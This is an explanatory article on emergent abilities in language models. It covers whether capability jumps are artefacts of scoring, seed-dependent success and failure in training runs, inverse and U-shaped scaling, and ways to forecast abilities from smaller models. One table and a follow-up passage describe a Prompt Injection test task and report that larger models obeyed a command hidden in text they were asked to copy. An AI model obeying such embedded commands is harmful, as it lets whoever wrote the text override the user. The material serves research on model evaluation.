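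The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this experiment's text and tokens. The general pattern has some independent support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial recall task and found that models of different sizes acquired one skill at about the same loss, around 0.065. In another version of the task, the smallest model acquired the skill at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. But loss doesn't always determine ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which, after a shift in the kind of data, two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on the tasks.

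### Jumps that survive a change of score

Performance on some tasks jumps even when the score is continuous or gives partial credit. Wei shows that the loss has a large kink on one BIG-bench task that involves writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. On other tasks, scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that jumps still appear in the literature under continuous measures and in tasks with only one step.

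Translation from French to English is one of the weaker counterexamples. Researchers score it with BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a reference version. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it multiplies the results for the different lengths. A translation that shares no run of four words with the reference therefore gets zero, even if it perfectly translates a three-word sentence. So a jump in BLEU could have the same cause as a jump in exact match. The kink in the loss is harder to dismiss, because the mirage argument depends on loss being smooth.

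Controlled experiments offer better evidence than old benchmark graphs. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), researchers mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, models learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds remained when the researchers measured loss. This is a counterexample to the idea that sharp changes always come from strict scoring. But the models stored facts rather than learning a general rule that handles new cases.

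Zhao and colleagues also found that training runs that differ only in their seeds still split into successes and failures under a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, change abruptly at the same point in training, though these measures describe a model's text more than its abilities.

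Newer evidence also supports gradual improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of publicly available models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. The large samples answer the complaint that the original graphs used only a handful of models, but the analysis combines models from many developers, trained on different data. If each model family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still look gradual.

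The original paper concludes that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", not that every jump is an artefact. The evidence supports this conclusion. A sudden rise in exact-match scores is, by itself, no reason to think that a model changed suddenly, and GPT-3's arithmetic improved more steadily than it appeared to in the famous graphs. The evidence doesn't show that all jumps would disappear under a better score, a stronger claim that people often draw from the paper's title. Barez and colleagues, reviewing the debate in late 2026, also conclude that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model.

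Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that both sides are looking at the wrong evidence. In the sciences the word comes from, they say, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict it. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules, and this requires no abrupt change. On their view, researchers would have to find such a simpler structure inside the network to show that an ability is emergent, whether its test scores rose smoothly or all at once.

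## Why do identical training runs split into successes and failures?

A graph of an emergent ability that includes only one training run at each model size may reflect luck as much as size. To measure the effect of luck, Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed.

The experiments used two tasks that follow simple rules. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, starting with the units, so that it can work out each carry before it needs it. The networks trained on counting lengths of up to 30 and were tested on 60. For addition, they trained on lengths of up to 35 and were tested on 40. Only a network that has learned the general rule should solve the longer problems.

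For each size, the team trained 250 networks on counting and 200 on addition. They varied size by changing either the number of layers (depth) or the number of attention heads in each layer (width). This made roughly 3,000 networks per task, each small enough to train on a single graphics processor within a few hours.

### Two clusters of runs

At the smallest sizes, every network failed to add numbers longer than those it had trained on. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. Statisticians call such a distribution bimodal. As the networks grew, the most common score leapt from low to high. But the share of runs that scored above 20%, which the team counted as successes, rose steadily, apart from a leap between two and three layers. The average score of the successful runs also rose steadily. (On the counting task, the average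 over all runs even fell for a while as networks got wider.)

A made-up example shows how a steady rise and a leap can occur together. Suppose successful runs always score 90%, failed runs always score 5%, and the chance of success goes up by 20 percentage points with each increase in size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
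| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

At size 1, 20% of runs score 90% and the other 80% score 5%, so the mean is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22%. The mean rises by 17 points with each increase in size, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between sizes 2 and 3.

Now suppose a research group does only one run per size, so it cannot see the steady rise in the mean. There is a 54% chance that its graph will show failures up to some size and successes from then on, which looks just like an emergent ability. The jump is most likely to come between sizes 2 and 3, but it could come one step earlier or later. There is a 39% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, and about an 8% chance that all four runs will have the same result.

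In real results, the scores of successful runs also improve with size, so one run per size can produce a gradual curve. Zhao's team drew a curve for each of the 250 counting seeds and used the breakthroughness and linearity formulas to find the most extreme ones. Seed 93 gave the most sudden curve, because its runs moved from the low cluster to the high one between two neighbouring sizes. Seed 205 gave the straightest curve, because its runs stayed in a cluster whose scores gradually improved.

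Seed 93 itself is not special. The same seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. The two seeds are also the extremes of 250, so they show possible outcomes rather than typical ones.

### Do the clusters survive a continuous score?

The team first scored the answers by exact match, which could have created the two clusters by itself, since it can turn a wide, even spread of ability into scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and mistakes are independent. Networks that get each token right 80% or 90% of the time would get about 0% and 1.5% of answers entirely right, while networks at 99.9% and 99.99% would get 96% and nearly 100%.

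To rule this out, the researchers also used a continuous error score. For each test problem, they took the loss on the token to which the network gave the lowest probability of being right, and then averaged these losses over all the problems:

error = average over problems of (largest loss on any token in the answer)

A small change in the network's probabilities makes only a small change in this score. The researchers used the worst token because mistakes were rare, and averaging over a long answer would have hidden them. Even with this score, the addition runs fell into two clusters. On the counting task, the failures were more spread out but still formed a visible bump.

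### The smallest network that can succeed

The chance of success mostly rose gradually with network size, but only after networks reached a certain size. Highly successful addition runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer networks of any width always failed at length 60, though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues call the size at which success first becomes possible the minimum capacity for a task.

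They also measured how far the distribution of scores at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. This distance dropped sharply at the minimum capacity but changed only gradually around the larger size at which the most common score jumped. So the distribution changes abruptly at a smaller size than the one at which a researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump.

It is hard to say exactly how abrupt this change is. Layers and heads come in whole numbers, so researchers can't add a fraction of one. And even if all 200 runs fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%. So an apparent minimum capacity could in some cases be the point at which success stops being very rare.

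### Exam questions and English grammar

Because the team couldn't afford to train hundreds of large language models from scratch, they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then retrained the whole network on mixtures of news text and practice questions for the MMLU exam, with 80 different resets for each mixture.

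When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%, which is worse than guessing, because these models hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. Every run of the larger model already did so at 10%.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. The researchers checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test gave p < 0.001, so if the true distribution had only one peak, a distance this large would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments. The models' average loss on their training text, by contrast, formed one smooth peak and did not show the split.

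But we can learn little from this experiment about whether the models understood history or law. The clusters differed mainly in whether the models gave valid answers at all, and a model that always does so can score 25% by guessing.

A third experiment, on English grammar, comes closer to testing understanding. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The training examples fit both rules, so the researchers could tell which one a network had learned only by testing it on sentences where the rules give different questions. For example, the correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

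Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on these sentences, so they didn't apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

This experiment also shows that the chance of success doesn't always change gradually. The team varied the share of other training sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80%. A change in the data, rather than in the size of the network, caused this jump.

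### Why the runs split

More than one solution can achieve a low loss on the training examples. Both grammar rules gave the right answer to every question in the training data, and the one-layer networks that failed to count to new lengths were almost perfect at the lengths used in training. Once a network has learned a solution that works on its training examples, the loss does little to push it toward a more general one. The network's starting values and the order of its examples can therefore determine which solution it learns.

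Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills in language models also compete for limited space in the network. A small model can't learn everything, so chance affects which skills it acquires, while a larger model has room for more. This would explain why larger models are more likely to succeed, but the experiments don't test it directly.

A similar split appears in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), where networks learned to solve equations by trial and error. With one training method, six of eight runs learned to solve several types of equation, and two stalled. Stalled runs in these experiments mostly solved the easiest type. What they had learned didn't carry over to new equations, where they repeated the same few steps.

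### What this changes in the debate

These results count against the view that better scoring would make the jumps disappear, because the runs still fell into separate clusters under continuous scores. Some networks had the skill while others of the same size lacked it.

The results are also a problem for the idea that an ability appears at a particular size. In these experiments, some small networks had the ability and some larger ones didn't, so above the minimum capacity, size changed the odds of success. A jump in a graph with one run per size therefore doesn't show how large a model has to be to have the ability.

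In a plain-language summary for ICML, the conference that published their paper, Zhao and colleagues write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all", but in the paper they say that the discontinuities are real. Both can be true if the summary is describing the chance of learning a skill, which mostly rises gradually with size, and the paper is describing individual networks, which either have the skill or don't.

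However, two clusters at the end of training don't show that any network learned suddenly, because a successful run might have improved slowly. Training also stopped after a fixed number of steps (10,000 for counting and 30,000 for addition), so some of the failures might have succeeded later.

Training settings may matter too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The share of settings that gave a loss close to the best possible rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. Zhao's team used the same learning rate for every network size within a task. Larger networks could therefore have succeeded more often partly because they are less sensitive to poor settings, and better settings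 might let smaller networks succeed more often.

### Do ordinary language models split in the same way?

The best evidence that ordinary training runs mostly turn out alike comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added 45 new runs to the original five, giving ten runs with different random seeds at each size, all fully trained on a large collection of English text. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on standard benchmarks and went through similar stages at similar times. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their performance dropped, which looks more like unstable training than a failure to learn one skill.

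This seriously limits how far we can generalise from Zhao's experiments, but runs with similar benchmark scores may have learned different things. Suppose a benchmark draws equally on 100 unrelated skills, and each run has a 60% chance of learning each one. About 95% of runs would learn between 50 and 70 skills, so their scores would be fairly close, yet any two runs would differ on about 48 skills. The Pythia runs were more alike than that, but they often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

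Tests of single skills on the same models do show a split. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the smaller models learned to continue a repeated string of numbers while others never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but ten runs can miss a split. If 10% of runs fail to learn a skill, a set of ten has a 35% chance of containing no failures.

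Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of runs from five of the ten seeds. The runs became more alike early in training, while they were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text, even though their average loss kept falling. Afterwards, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest never did. The runs differed most on rare words.

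All of these models are small by current standards, and repeating the experiments with hundreds of large ones would be expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight random seeds, and substantial differences remained when the researchers kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting values. Chance therefore still affects accuracy at that size, but eight runs are too few to tell whether the results form two clusters or a broad spread.

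## Why do larger models sometimes get worse before they get better?

If identical runs can succeed or fail by chance, a larger network will sometimes do worse than a smaller one. But on some tasks, larger models do worse across several model families, which chance can't easily explain. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if the score recovers at still larger sizes.

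### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, with prizes of up to $100,000. Entrants tested their ideas on GPT-3. The organisers then ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the entrants couldn't use, so a quirk of GPT-3 wasn't enough to win. Wrong official answers could also make larger models look worse, so the organisers paid people to answer a sample of the questions. These people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

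Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a higher prize, partly because many tasks didn't convincingly show that the failure would matter in practice. The organisers proposed four causes: the model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitates common human errors, does an easier task instead of the real one, or is misled by correct examples in the prompt.

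Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM. The largest used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 50%. Prompt Injection is instead scored by loss, so lower is better.

| Proposed cause | Task | What the model must do | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
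|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memorised text | Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memorised text | Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Memorised text | Prompt Injection | Copy a text without obeying a command inside it | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
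| Human errors | Modus Tollens | Judge the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Easier task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Easier task | NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Easier task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
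| Easier task | Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

Wei and his co-authors label six tasks as U-shaped, four as still inverse (Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown) and one, Repetitive Algebra, as rising throughout. These labels are rough. Only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, end above the smallest model's score. They label Prompt Injection as inverse even though its loss improved between the two largest sizes. Each curve has only four points, and the smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens while the others were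 trained on 780 billion.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on Prompt Injection, where the models in the original contest got worse after about 10²¹ operations of training computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't copy the text, while the largest could follow instructions well enough to obey the hidden command. After the contest, they received some results for GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

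### A bad bet that happened to win

Each prompt in Hindsight Neglect starts with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays, loses $900, and the answer given is that he made the wrong decision. Across the ten examples, all the good bets win and all the bad bets lose.

The prompt then describes David, who has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The expected value of his bet, the average result if he played many times, is

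0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

so he made the wrong decision too. But a model that has picked up from the examples that winners decide well and losers decide badly will answer that he was right. The same rule goes wrong when a good bet happens to lose. A 70% chance of earning $250 against a 30% chance of losing $5 is worth $173.50 on average, and it was worth taking even if the player ends up losing the $5.

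PaLM's score of 20% at 8 billion parameters is therefore more informative than its 47% at 1 billion. A model that guesses gets about half the answers right. To get only 20% right, it must follow some rule fairly consistently, and swapping all its answers would raise its score to 80%. The larger model had learned a rule that the smaller one hadn't, but it was the wrong rule for this task.

The dip is also easy to miss. Without the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores would be 47%, 45% and 88%, which would look just like an emergent ability.

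### Learning an easier task first

Wei and colleagues suggest that most of these curves have the same explanation. Each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as checking whether the player won. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which leads them to wrong answers. Large models can do the true task and ignore the distractor.

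A little algebra shows why this needs no sudden change. Suppose a model applies the true rule to a share t of the questions and the distractor rule to a share d, and guesses on the rest. If there are two options and the distractor rule always picks the wrong one, then

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

Accuracy falls while d grows faster than t and recovers once t grows faster. Both shares can change smoothly throughout. The 20% score on Hindsight Neglect requires d to exceed t by 60 percentage points, so on these assumptions the model judged at least 60% of the bets by their outcome.

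Sometimes the distractor task is a step towards the true one. One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model has to connect beagles with dogs before it can use the "not" correctly. If it learns the connection first, it picks "dog" and its score drops, even though it has learned one of the two skills the question requires.

Wei's team call this explanation speculative and didn't test it directly, but their experiments with prompts give it some support. With one solved example in the prompt, all four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written-out reasoning, the largest PaLM's score on NeQA rose from 62% to 89%. This suggests the model could already do the true task and the original prompt hadn't made clear which task to do. But adding the reasoning lowered its score on Sig Figs from 73% to 33%. Part of the change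 may come from the format, because the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two.

Not every dip requires this explanation. On Modus Tollens, the right answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that always prefers "Yes" scores 100% and one that always prefers "No" scores 0%. The drop from 100% to 0% could come from a change in which word the models prefer, without any change in logical ability.

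### When opposite trends cancel out

Inverse scaling may also go unnoticed when the overall score looks flat. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On the easiest questions it rose, fell and rose again. Up to about 3 × 10²² operations, the two trends roughly cancelled out. Beyond that point, performance improved on both the hardest and easiest questions, and the overall score rose sharply.

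These made-up scores show how this can happen when half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Although the other two columns change at every step, the last column makes it look as if the model learns nothing for three sizes and then suddenly improves.

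Wu and Lo adopt the distractor explanation for the hard questions. One question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". The small models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the "doesn't" wouldn't explain that. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new examples fall as it gets larger, rise as it starts to fit the noise in its training data, and then fall again. They don't test whether this happened here.

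The way the questions were sorted could produce some of this pattern by itself. A question counts as hard if the models below the take-off point gave its right answer little probability. Suppose these models have learned nothing about the subjects, but the medium-sized ones all give extra probability to the same letter. Questions where that letter is right will count as easy and show a hump at medium size, while the others will count as hard and show a dip. The hump and dip will cancel out because no model has learned anything yet.

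One of the paper's examples looks a little like this. Asked which product comes from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. The largest model probably hadn't lost the fact. It spread its probability fairly evenly over the options on most of the sample questions, so it may have been less confident in this answer format. In the paper's favour, three tasks on which models improve steadily showed no such opposing trends when Wu and Lo sorted their questions in the same way.

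Wu and Lo measured how much probability the model gave the right option compared with the other options. When they used plain accuracy instead, accuracy on the hardest questions dropped to nearly 0% and mostly stayed there. So a continuous score, which smooths out some jumps, can also reveal a dip and recovery that accuracy misses.

Another kind of dip comes from averaging over training runs. In the counting experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the average accuracy of 250 runs fell and then rose as four-layer networks got wider. Successful runs (those scoring at least 50%) kept improving. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. For example, if failed runs score 5%, and successful runs improve from 90% to 95% while their share falls from 80% to 50%, the average drops from 73% to 50%.

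The Prize compared individual models, so it couldn't detect this. Similar trends across model families make chance an unlikely explanation for the results on most of its tasks, but the odds of a poor result could still have changed with model size.

### Newer models that go wrong by writing more

The Prize tasks were designed to make models err. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks by testing 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. The larger models wrote about 59% more text on these problems, and Hakim argues that the extra text led to their mistakes.

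To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones, with and without an instruction to keep answers short. Without the instruction, the small models scored 84% and the larger ones 40%. With it, the small models lost 3 points and the larger ones gained 26, which cut the gap from 44 points to 15. The larger models moved ahead on the school mathematics problems and on science questions from the MMLU exam. The small models still led by 19 points on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, and short answers didn't help on a reading test.

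This shows that the larger models could solve many problems they had been getting wrong. It is weaker evidence that wordiness caused the errors. Hakim had selected the problems because larger models did badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt could have improved their results somewhat. Comparing the instruction with an unrelated change of wording would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

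More reasoning can also hurt a single model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that asked them to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, but also included irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when prompted to reason more. When the researchers didn't set how much DeepSeek R1 reasoned, its accuracy on questions with five distracting statements fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The drop didn't appear when they set the amount of reasoning, so R1's long answers may have resulted from confusion more than they caused it.

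The same paper includes a distractor task. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. For instance, they described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the famous puzzle and tried to solve that instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. But scaling reasoning length is different from scaling model size, and performance on the old Prize tasks declined little with longer reasoning.

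The broadest recent evidence comes from models that also process images. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of them from four families, comparing pairs from the same family on one category of question at a time. The larger model scored higher in about 75% of the 10,434 comparisons. In 375 (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

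They then asked both models in each of these 375 cases to reason step by step. The smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model took the lead in 101. As in Hakim's study, the lead would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked cases with large gaps. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 cases, so the larger one often caught up without improving much.

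### Is a lower score a loss of understanding?

These results refute the claim that every ability grows steadily with size, but they don't show that understanding as a whole shrinks, even temporarily. McKenzie's team defines inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse as the loss on ordinary text improves, so the models that scored lower on these tasks were better at predicting text in general.

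What a drop in score means depends largely on how the smaller model got its higher score. Small models do well on Resisting Correction by copying a misspelt word, and larger ones fail because they correct it, which takes more knowledge of English. On Hindsight Neglect, the small model was guessing, so its higher score didn't reflect an understanding of good bets. The medium-sized model had found a rule that works on new cases but answers a different question from the one asked. Children go through something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

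Some of the cases in images are harder to explain. In the Molmo family, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 79% of a set of jigsaw questions, while the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59%. The smaller model was clearly not just guessing, and the larger one seemed worse at this skill. But size may not be the reason, because these are separate networks, and models in the same family can differ in their training data and in the component that processes images. Saxena and colleagues also found that such losses were rare across a wide range of sizes. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model led the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

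## Can a jump be forecast from smaller models?

On Hindsight Neglect, the two smallest PaLM models scored 47% and 20%, which gave no reason to expect 88% from the largest. Wei argues that extending a flat curve can't predict a later rise either. But forecasters can use more than the task score. Small models may show early signs of an ability if researchers give them thousands of attempts, train them briefly on the task, or look at what else they can do.

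### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still have a small chance of success on each question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such chances with a method they call PassUntil. The model answers the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until r of its answers are right. If that takes K attempts, then

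estimated chance of success = r / K

The team set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts. They sampled answers because some questions, such as programming problems, have many correct solutions, so they couldn't read the chance of success directly from the model's token probabilities.

To turn these estimates into a forecast, they assumed that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

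P(N) = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that differ between tasks. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log P) = log c − α log N, which is a straight line when plotted against log N. A forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it. Here is a made-up example:

| Parameters | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.001% |
| 300 million | 0.1% |
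| 3 billion | 1.6% |
| 30 billion | 8.3% |
| 300 billion | 22% |

The first two rows are enough to calculate all the others, because each tenfold increase in size multiplies −log P by 0.6. On a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each, the two smallest models would most likely both score zero, and the forecaster could not use those scores to predict how the larger models would do.

Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They used the smaller models to predict how often the largest would solve the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and were off by 0.05%. OpenAI had already reported forecasting some of GPT-4's scores from much smaller models, but hadn't disclosed its method.

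However, the forecast covered only a short range. The second-largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest used only about two and a half times as much computation. The estimates are also too high when success is rare. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first right answer, lucky early successes raise the average estimate to about 7 in 1,000. Stopping at the second right answer lowers it to about 2 in 1,000.

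On some tasks, performance didn't follow the straight line. It improved smoothly but sped up more than the formula predicts, a pattern the team calls accelerated emergence. They suggest this happens when several circuits can do the same task and larger models rely on better ones. A forecaster using the formula would have underestimated the larger models on these tasks, even though performance never jumped.

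PassUntil also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works. On a multiple-choice exam, lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

### Giving small models some practice

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a method that also works on multiple-choice exams. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that is only given a few examples in its prompt, so the ability shows up in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples made the ability show up in even weaker models.

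They describe performance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level, A is how steeply performance rises and E is the loss at which it begins to rise. They then fit a second formula for how E shifts with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

Suppose k = 0.1, a = 1 and C = 2. With natural logarithms, performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.85 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.62 after 500. To forecast what happens without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With five examples, the formula gives a loss of 2.16. A lab whose best model has a loss of 2.4 could expect the ability to appear once the loss falls by another 0.24.

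The team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. As in the experiments of Du and colleagues, models with the same loss behaved alike, so the team could use checkpoints from a single training run instead of a series of models. They fit the formulas using only models that still performed at chance when prompted. On four benchmarks (the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar), the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases they could predict the rise using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

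An error of 0.1 is substantial, because under the 2020 scaling law a model needs about 1.8 times as many parameters to lower its loss from 2.2 to 2.1. The researchers also chose benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded. This was a sensible way to check the forecasts, but it doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Forecasters also have to know which ability to look for and have examples of it, so the method doesn't help with the surprises that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

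Still, the results suggest that small models have at least part of these abilities. The most informative fine-tuning sets often had only a few hundred examples, probably too few to teach school mathematics from scratch. The models must have learned much of what they needed in pretraining, though some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

### Predicting one ability from others

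Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few general factors could summarise the models' benchmark scores, much as a few abilities might explain a student's marks in many subjects. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into these factors, but the relationship between the factors and the scores was the same for all families.

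Several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted this way. One such curve is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is a weighted sum of the factors. As s rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Although s rises steadily, someone watching only the score would see a surge in the middle.

Ruan used this approach to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that take many steps, from its results on simpler tests. This is useful when the harder test is expensive or dangerous to run. But the approach predicts one score of an existing model from its other scores. Forecasting an untrained model would also require predicting its factors, and the efficiency of a new model family is unknown until somebody has built part of it.

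### Where the forecasts break down

Because developers can forecast loss, one way to forecast a test score is to forecast the probability of the right answer and then convert it into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that this conversion loses much of the information, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options.

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will assign a 40% probability to the right answer on every question of a multiple-choice exam, the model's score could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how it divides the other 60% among the wrong options. The forecaster would have to predict those probabilities too.

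The probabilities a model gives to different answers are hard to predict, because a model that learns to reject an absurd option may shift its probability to the right answer or to a more tempting mistake. Snell's and Ruan's methods avoid this problem by working with scores throughout. But they need models that already score above chance, either on the task itself after fine-tuning or on other tests.

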